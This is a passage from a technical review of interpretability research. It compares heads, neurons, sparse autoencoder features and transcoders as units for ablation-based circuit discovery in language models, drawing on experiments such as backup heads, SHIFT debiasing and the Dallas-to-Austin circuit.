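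Only GPT-2 small has documented backup heads, so the tests on other models used a different standard. In eight models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, the team removed the four strongest induction heads. They then removed ten more heads selected by each method and measured how much further the model's predictions on repeated sequences worsened. The heads selected by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7. The average factor was 6.9 for the best gradient-based score from the IOI test, computed on the intact model. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage in GPT-2 small therefore did not appear in these models, perhaps because the additional induction heads were already active and could be found without a special test.

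### Other groups of heads

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a larger gap in small transformers that sort lists of numbers. Each network had 16 heads and four MLP blocks. Ye picked out components that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing a network's whole group lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye's figure of a 14-fold difference compares the drop for the group with the average drop for one member. The ratio to the sum of the separate drops would be considerably smaller.

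The results also varied widely across the ten networks. In one, the average single deletion slightly improved accuracy, while the joint deletion reduced it from 73 per cent to zero. In another, the average single deletion lowered accuracy by 9 points and the joint deletion lowered it by only 14, less than two average single deletions combined. The score may exaggerate the effect, because it counts a list as wrong if even one number is out of place. Several deletions that each make a number slightly less certain could together make most lists wrong, even if no component compensates for another.

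In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed whole groups of heads without first choosing a task. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token, grouped heads whose focus rose and fell together, and removed one group per test. In the language model OLMo 1B, removing a group of ten heads cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent, while removing random groups of ten slightly lowered the loss. Xu judged that all four tests on two ordinary transformers succeeded, one of them weakly. The fifth test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, and removing a group of 22 heads improved that model's predictions.

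Xu did not report deletions of single heads, so the study shows that some groups of heads matter but not that single deletions would have missed them. In Pythia 1B, removing nine heads lowered the logit of the correct token by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu attributes this to later layers partly reconstructing the missing output, but there is a simpler explanation. The loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to the others, so the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much on average. A shift shared by most tokens would produce the same numbers without any reconstruction.

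A search can also build up a joint deletion step by step. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find heads that copy domain names and IP addresses from a prompt. At each step, the search removes the head that causes the largest additional damage, given the heads already removed. It can therefore identify a backup head once the head it replaces is gone. However, the search considers only the 30 heads with the largest single-deletion effects, so it would probably never test a fully dormant backup.

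### Small groups of neurons

Researchers can test every combination of components in a small group. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly received high attribution scores on the same prompts. One group of six neurons across six layers makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the predictions by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

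The team then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, after ablating nearly every other MLP neuron in those layers:

| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Here "the strongest" means the neuron that gives the lowest divergence, 0.68, when the other five are removed. But deleting only that neuron from the full group changes almost nothing, so a single-deletion test in this setting would rate all six neurons as dispensable.

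Removing a single neuron can also have a large effect, however. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The team also kept only groups whose joint removal had a large effect, so the selection favours joint effects. With groups of at most 128 neurons, the team could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with about 3 per cent for shuffled groups.

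*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four critical neurons in each of two Llama-3.2 models. Masking one, two or three of them did mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Even testing every pair and trio would have missed this collapse.

Shilov and colleagues describe their six neurons as voting redundantly, but the numbers would look similar if the neurons added to the logits without compensating for one another. Suppose vowel words lead other words by 6 logits, and each of the six neurons contributes 2 logits to that lead. Deleting one neuron reduces the lead to 4, which lowers the probability of a vowel word from 0.998 to 0.982 and gives a divergence of 0.011. Deleting all six turns the lead into −6 and gives a divergence of 5.97. The joint divergence is about 90 times the sum of the separate ones, although the effects on the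 logits add up exactly, because probabilities hardly change while one option is far ahead. This cannot explain the IOI result, because its margin is measured in logits.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also measured logits and found much less interaction. It tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which in this example asks for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, in 28 of 32 cases across all questions and models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

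Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets well, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90. The sums slightly overstated the joint effects, which were only about 80 per cent as large as predicted. Fewer than 2 per cent of pairs had a detectable interaction. But Yavuz chose the neurons by the measured or estimated effect of changing each one alone, which would exclude neurons that matter only in combination.

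Although the effects were nearly additive, the 12 neurons were not a unique explanation. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the original margin was small and a few neurons were enough to overturn it.

Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a large joint effect can also mislead. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Replacing the same 12 activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the margin depended on, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

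### Redundancy, normalisation or superposition

The backup heads in the IOI circuit show that removing components one at a time from a trained language model can make them seem much less important than they are, though this doesn't establish that superposition is the reason.

To test whether normalisation explains the backups' growth, Gong and colleagues recorded the scaling factors of the intact model and reused them during the ablations, so that the remaining contributions could not grow through rescaling. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, so normalisation explains some of it but not most. The AUC rose to 0.983 because other heads grew less.

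Redundancy fits the remaining evidence well. The backup heads attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and the documented ones can copy it to the output. Each seems to perform a version of the whole task rather than an unintelligible fragment of it. A model with plenty of spare dimensions could contain such duplicates, so their existence does not imply that the model is short of dimensions.

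The same heads might still be in superposition with others. Testing that would require evidence about the other features they carry, specifically whether the heads write more features than they have dimensions for and whether deleting a head causes interference among those features. An experiment that measures one margin on one kind of sentence cannot provide that evidence.

Removing a direction instead of a component comes closer to testing whether a feature is spread over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) does this in a language model with specially designed MLP blocks. Ablating one unit that distinguishes function words (such as "the" and "of") from content words changed the predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the first layer's output, which removes the contribution of every unit that writes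 along it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Later layers evidently could not compensate for the missing direction, so single deletions probably had little effect because of something within the first layer. This does not establish superposition, because features that are merely rotated relative to the units are also spread over many of them.

Changing the unit does not guarantee that effects add up, either. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) deletes learned features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Deleting two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the effect expected from their separate deletions, and deleting three had 0.59 times. The separate effects therefore overstate the joint one, which is the opposite of the IOI pattern. The study attributes this to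 redundancy, but features that feed into one another would also produce it.

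## Learned feature directions as the units to keep or discard

If features don't line up with neurons or heads, researchers can try to learn the directions the features lie along and prune those instead. Most attempts use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Kissane and colleagues applied to attention outputs. Pruning learned directions avoids some of the errors of deleting single neurons, but others return in a new form, because the training that produces the features rewards short descriptions of the activations, and a short description may not match how the model works.

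### Rewriting an activation as a sum

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, and $f(x)$ holds the activations of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ keeps these activations at zero or above. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $v_i$ of feature $i$. Training minimizes

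$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term penalizes a poor copy of $x$. The second penalizes many active features, or strongly active ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In the earlier case of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, the activation is (−1/2, √3/2) when only feature 2 is active. An SAE with the right three directions encodes this as (0, 1, 0), and ablating feature 2 subtracts its direction and leaves (0, 0). The ablation doesn't change the activations for inputs that contain only feature 1 or only feature 3. Deleting neurons can't remove feature 2 while leaving the other two features unchanged. Similarly, a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons becomes one SAE unit that carries the whole effect.

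Whatever the SAE fails to copy goes into an error term $\varepsilon(x)$, which makes the description exact:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Even an SAE with perfect directions can leave an error. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, its direction has length 1, and the SAE assigns it an activation $f$ with a penalty of $\lambda f$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $f$ is 0.95, leaving an error of 0.05. In an early version of their work on the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that errors accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, although their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had entries.

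### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues apply the usual method for finding a circuit to a graph whose nodes are features and error terms. They split the activations at each layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) into features and an error term, which counts as a single node however many dimensions it has. They score nodes and edges with gradients, discard those below a threshold, and use mean ablation to measure faithfulness and completeness on new prompts.

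The team tested this on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In the hardest kind to follow by eye, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They also ran the same procedure with neurons in place of features:

| Model | Feature and error nodes for most of the task score | Neurons for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
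| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The gap in completeness was similar. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance, whereas doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The table's comparison unfairly favors the features, as Marks and colleagues partly acknowledge. It counts an error node as one node, the same as a neuron, even though an error node in Pythia-70M's residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, the circuits could no longer reach a high score. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test prompts contained different ones. Arora and colleagues later re-ran the comparison with the neurons inside MLP blocks instead of the coordinates of block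 outputs, and the gap between features and neurons closed.

The circuits that the team inspected were smaller and explained less. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Both circuits contain features that detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Other features detect the clause's boundaries and help carry the number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible, but the nodes recover only about a fifth of the task score.

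Features can also show that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of text automatically and found a circuit for each group. One group consisted of counting sequences, such as numbered steps in instructions. Its circuit contained general features for "the next item in a series" and narrower ones that detected a repeated label and copied the number that had followed it.

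### Discarding what a task should not use

Marks and colleagues then used deletion to change a model. In their method, SHIFT, a researcher finds the feature circuit behind a classifier, inspects each feature, and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task. The researcher can then retrain the classifier on the same data to recover any lost accuracy.

They tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels did not determine whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The Pythia circuit had 67 features, and the team judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gendered language. They measured accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, the gender column shows how often the output matched the person's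 gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

In Gemma, the ablations also removed most of the dependence on gender but damaged the classifier more, leaving accuracy on the worst group at 50.0 per cent. Retraining on the biased data raised this to 92.9 per cent without bringing the bias back. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect in either model.

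The neuron test had an advantage over SHIFT because the team used the balanced labels to choose the neurons. They had given up on choosing by hand because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They think the test did poorly because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped with profession. If so, this is a real case of a deletion damaging a feature that the researchers wanted to keep. But the test also allowed only as many neurons as features, and the agreement circuits had needed at least ten times more neurons than features, so part of the difference may come from the small number of neurons.

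### Choosing heads by their features

An SAE can also help a researcher choose among the original components. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) trains one on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. Half of the prompts require the task, and the other half are near-copies with no right answer. For indirect object identification, the near-copies replace the repeated name with a third one.

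For each head and prompt, the method records only the number of the most active feature, which serves as a code. If $P$ is the set of codes that a head uses on the real prompts and $N$ the set it uses on the near-copies, the head's score is

$$u = \frac{|P \setminus N|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

A head might have codes 3, 17 and 40 on the real prompts and codes 3 and 8 on the near-copies. Two of its four distinct codes, 17 and 40, appear only on the real prompts, so it scores 0.5. Heads that score above a cut-off go into the circuit.

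With ten training prompts and less than 15 seconds of computing, this method recovered the known circuits for three tasks better than ACDC and two other methods, except that ACDC scored higher on the edges of one circuit. It also found heads that make the right answer less likely, which ACDC tends to miss.

O'Neill and Bui's method selects heads without ablating any, so it does not test whether a change in a head's output between the two sets of prompts affects later layers. They also judged the method against circuits that earlier researchers had built out of heads, so agreement with those circuits cannot show that heads are the right unit.

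A learned feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", where the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how their activations varied with the model's answers across prompts. Ablating the top feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but it barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

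Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for linear probes. A probe on the last token predicts no effect for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, however much the output depends on it. These results favour the gradient scores in sparse feature circuits over any selection based on activity alone.

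### Transcoders

SAEs describe what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. To find out how a feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it, a researcher still has to go through the block's neurons, and the answer changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces the block with a transcoder. This has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the block's input $r$ and learns to predict the block's output $m$:

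$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Suppose feature $i$ in one transcoder writes along $d_i$ and feature $j$ in a later transcoder reads along $e_j$. Apart from normalisation, the direct connection between them through the residual stream has strength $d_i \cdot e_j$ on every input. Feature $i$'s direct contribution to feature $j$ on a particular prompt is this strength multiplied by feature $i$'s activation.

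Several layers may strengthen the same feature one after another, and separate transcoders would then list it once per layer. To avoid this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

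$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

When the team replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model in this way, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original model's top prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80 per cent, so the match on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

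To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Pruning the graph of these contributions typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

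Error nodes in these graphs have no incoming edges, so the graphs do not explain where their values come from. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. They therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions, which were mostly right in broad terms.

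### Error that no feature explains

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary experiments, looks more closely at the error nodes in Gemma-2-2B's circuit for agreement across a relative clause. It reports that some faithfulness scores were meaningless because the full model barely preferred one verb to the other, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Keeping only prompts with a clear preference lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on roughly half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

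When they then ablated the residual stream's error nodes at the last token in all but the last two layers, faithfulness dropped to 0.13. Restoring just 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Those features evidently depend on something in the earlier errors, so a circuit that keeps the features but discards the errors would remove the features' inputs.

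Attribution scores also underestimated the combined effect of the errors. Ablating the errors of eight neighbouring layers could do more damage than ablating features with a larger total score. A researcher who discards errors one by one because each has a low score could therefore lose much of the computation, as can happen with neurons.

It is unclear what the errors contain. A comment on the report cites Engels and others, who found that a linear function of the activation can predict only about half of the error. That half may contain features the SAE has not learned, and the SAE may have introduced the rest. If so, removing the error could do harm simply by giving later layers an unusual input. But swapping the errors between prompts also shifted the model's choice of verb, which suggests they carry some information about the prompt.

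One response is to measure how much the errors matter overall. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace one layer's activations with the SAE's copy and prove that

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss, and $R(h)$ is the expected loss with a copy built from a fixed pool of features. The term $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average change in loss that the SAE's copy causes, $\eta$ is the chance that a new input needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. In tests on three language models, the estimated bound was lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among tokens. Later layers gave better bounds in Llama-3-8B, but depth made much less difference in GPT-2 small.

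Beating a uniform guess is a weak test of a circuit. The bound also applies to the average loss on general text with one layer replaced, and an error that is small on average can still be large on the few prompts that involve a particular task.

### Features that split and combine

A larger dictionary usually leaves less error, but it also changes the features. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, this feature splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. They studied such changes by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They mostly used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

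Adding a feature from a larger SAE improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations when the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. It made the reconstruction worse when the dictionary already had a similar feature, because both features then contributed the same information. Both outcomes were common, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones partly represented the same information with different features.

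Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller ones at once. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could use six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty is lower with nine. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, a blue square takes two features with a total activation of 2, while a single "blue square" direction of length 1 gives the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

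To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The first SAE's features therefore aren't the smallest meaningful units, even when they are easy to interpret.

Features that combine colour and shape therefore lead to both errors of deletion. A researcher who ablates "blue square" to study colour also removes the shape. If the dictionary has 100 features that each combine blue with a different shape, and the shapes are equally common, each feature accounts for one per cent of blue's average effect. A cut-off of two per cent would discard them all, as it did with the feature spread over 100 neurons.

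Split features are still easier to deal with than neurons. On a prompt with a blue square, the "blue square" feature carries the whole effect of the colour, so scoring features one prompt at a time avoids the problem. Attribution graphs do this, but each graph explains only one prompt. Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists, but doubt that training larger SAEs will find one.

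### The features that fire most

Choosing the right size may not be enough if the most active features are also the hardest to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 SAEs for this. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature supplies:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

For each sampled feature, a language model wrote an explanation of when it fires. A language model then used the explanation to try to rank three new examples by activation. A random guess would be right one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it was not clear in two of the seven types of SAE.

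The evidence for redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features fire in different contexts, and Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the test data, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of "aim", by 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second.

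If one researcher's prompts contain only "the" and another's contain only possessives, each would discard the feature that fires on the other's prompts, and their circuits might have no unit in common even if the model does the same thing in both cases. A minority of the feature pairs with similar output directions, 21.5 per cent, fired at largely separate places in this way. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the most dominant features for overlap before using them in a circuit, and a researcher could then ablate similar ones together. But dominance measures a feature's activity rather than its effect, and the Turkish example shows that deleting a very active feature may hardly matter.

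### Transcoders that take shortcuts

Splitting and sharding make an SAE's description of an activation harder to use, but the description can still be accurate. A transcoder can fail more seriously, by producing the right output with a different method from the network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes absolute values using two neurons for each input, as described earlier. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same solution.

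Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced all three outputs, because training penalizes one active feature less than three. The original network has no such special case. On the repeated input, ablating the original network's neuron for position 1 removes the first output, but ablating the transcoder's ordinary feature for position 1 has no effect because that feature is already inactive.

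As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian is the table of slopes that shows how each output responds to each input. The penalty removed the special feature in the toy network, although some other features came out slightly rotated. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds many small slopes that a good explanation should ignore.

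Cross-layer transcoders have more opportunities for shortcuts because their early features can write directly to late layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a network that computes a logical function in two steps. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer computes whether both pairs differ.

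The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final output directly, as in a lookup table. This circuit still produces the final output when the intermediate results are deleted, whereas the same deletion in the original network makes the second layer output "no" every time. Transcoders trained for each layer separately kept the two steps.

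The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* encourages such shortcuts. It charges each feature

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_i\rVert\,a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature never costs more than $\lambda$, however many layers it writes to.

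Language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders spread them evenly. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs worked alongside features for words about selling. In the cross-layer version, the answer was connected mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorized the text.

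Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. This supports the account with an intermediate step, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the model may also rely on memory. Penalizing each layer's output separately would remove the advantage features gain by writing to many layers, though doing so in an informal trial with Qwen 3 barely changed how the features were distributed. Splitting up the original weights, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, avoids training a substitute for the MLP block.

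## Heads, neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 each compare different units on a fixed task. One found that a few hundred neurons account for a grammatical behaviour about as well as learned features do. The other found that the neurons behind a task rarely recur from one example to the next. The studies define a neuron in nearly the same way, so their apparent disagreement comes from what they measured.

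### Reading neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues set out to test the belief that neurons make poor units for circuits. They worked with Llama models, whose MLP blocks differ slightly from the plain form described earlier. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function called SiLU:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,r) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,r), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

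The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The last matrix, the down-projection, combines the neurons' activations into the block's output. Arora and colleagues deleted entries of $h$, whereas earlier comparisons had deleted coordinates of $m$.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a block has 14,336 neurons and an output of 4,096 coordinates. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural and writes this signal with equal strength to every coordinate. Keeping that neuron preserves the whole signal, but keeping 100 output coordinates preserves only 2.4 per cent of it. The signal looks distributed only because the researcher measured it after the neuron's output was spread across the coordinates.

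With integrated gradients as the attribution score, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis inside the block. Activation scores also had a wider spread and more outliers than output-coordinate scores, which helps a procedure that keeps only the highest scores. The output-coordinate scores were concentrated in the last two layers.

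### Relevance patching

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, so the team also changed the attribution score to relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues had developed at about the same time in *RelP* (2025). RelP has the same form as the simple gradient estimate, but it takes the slope from a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the given prompt. The copy holds constant where each head attends, the scale factor in each normalisation step, and the ratio of SiLU's output to its input.

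This can help with SiLU, for example, which reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of −1.28, where its slope is zero. A plain gradient therefore gives that input no importance, although setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP instead uses the ratio −0.28/−1.28 = 0.22 as the slope, and multiplying this by the input change of 1.28 gives the full output change of 0.28.

RelP halves the share given to each of the two readings, because the shares would otherwise add up to twice the product of the readings. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Each reading multiplied by its slope also gives 6, so the two shares add up to 12 before halving and 6 after. Without this rule, a path through ten MLP blocks would count $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times.

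Freezing the attention patterns gives a score of zero to any neuron that matters only because it changes where a later head attends.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with actual ablations on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a standard benchmark whose units are heads and whole blocks. There, RelP and a simple gradient score both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

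RelP does not close the gap between neurons and features by itself. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to repeat Marks and colleagues' agreement test on Pythia-70M but kept the earlier definition of a neuron, and neurons still needed far larger circuits than features. Reading neurons before the down-projection therefore seems to be the more important of the two changes, although Pythia-70M is also much smaller than Llama.

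### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested both changes on the four kinds of subject-verb agreement that Marks and colleagues had used. A typical pair of prompts is "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and the metric is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". For each kind of agreement, the team averaged attribution scores over 300 pairs and kept the highest-scoring units. They then mean-ablated all the others and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The features came from public SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. An SAE's error term could join the circuit if its attribution score was high enough.

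With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved those SAE circuits only slightly and did not improve circuits from the residual stream's SAEs, so neurons gained most from it. Neurons also kept their advantage over output coordinates when they were scored without corrupted prompts and when zero ablation was used. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neurons performed nearly as well as SAE features.

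The figure of 200 makes the circuit sound simpler than it is because the graph contains no attention heads, which keep running while the researcher ablates neurons. Only attention can carry the subject's grammatical number from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase, so the circuit leaves out a necessary step. The number of distinct neurons is lower than 200, however, because the figure counts a neuron separately at each token position.

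Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team also needed about 100,000 connections (edges), or about 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but could not read through how they interact across that many edges in the same time.

Many neurons in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" have understandable roles. Near the noun, middle-layer neurons respond to whether it is plural, and one of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last token, late-layer neurons respond to verb forms. But the neuron with the highest score has positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. This neuron evidently helps the model choose a verb, but the label "singular" would describe only part of what it does.

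### The Texas circuit

The agreement test shows that a small set of neurons can reproduce a behaviour. To test whether such a set can also explain a behaviour, Arora and colleagues used a question that Anthropic researchers had studied in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

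They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. They used no corrupted prompt, so the score measured each neuron's contribution relative to zero. They kept the 257 neurons that each supplied at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the five highest logits. They then picked by hand 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which an automatic system had written in earlier work. The 23 fell into six groups that matched those in the transcoder study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

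The team then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

The steering is good evidence that five of the groups affect the answer in the expected way. The match with the transcoder study is weaker evidence, because the team chose the neurons based on their descriptions and assigned no role to the other 234. Some of the chosen neurons also lack a single clear meaning. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

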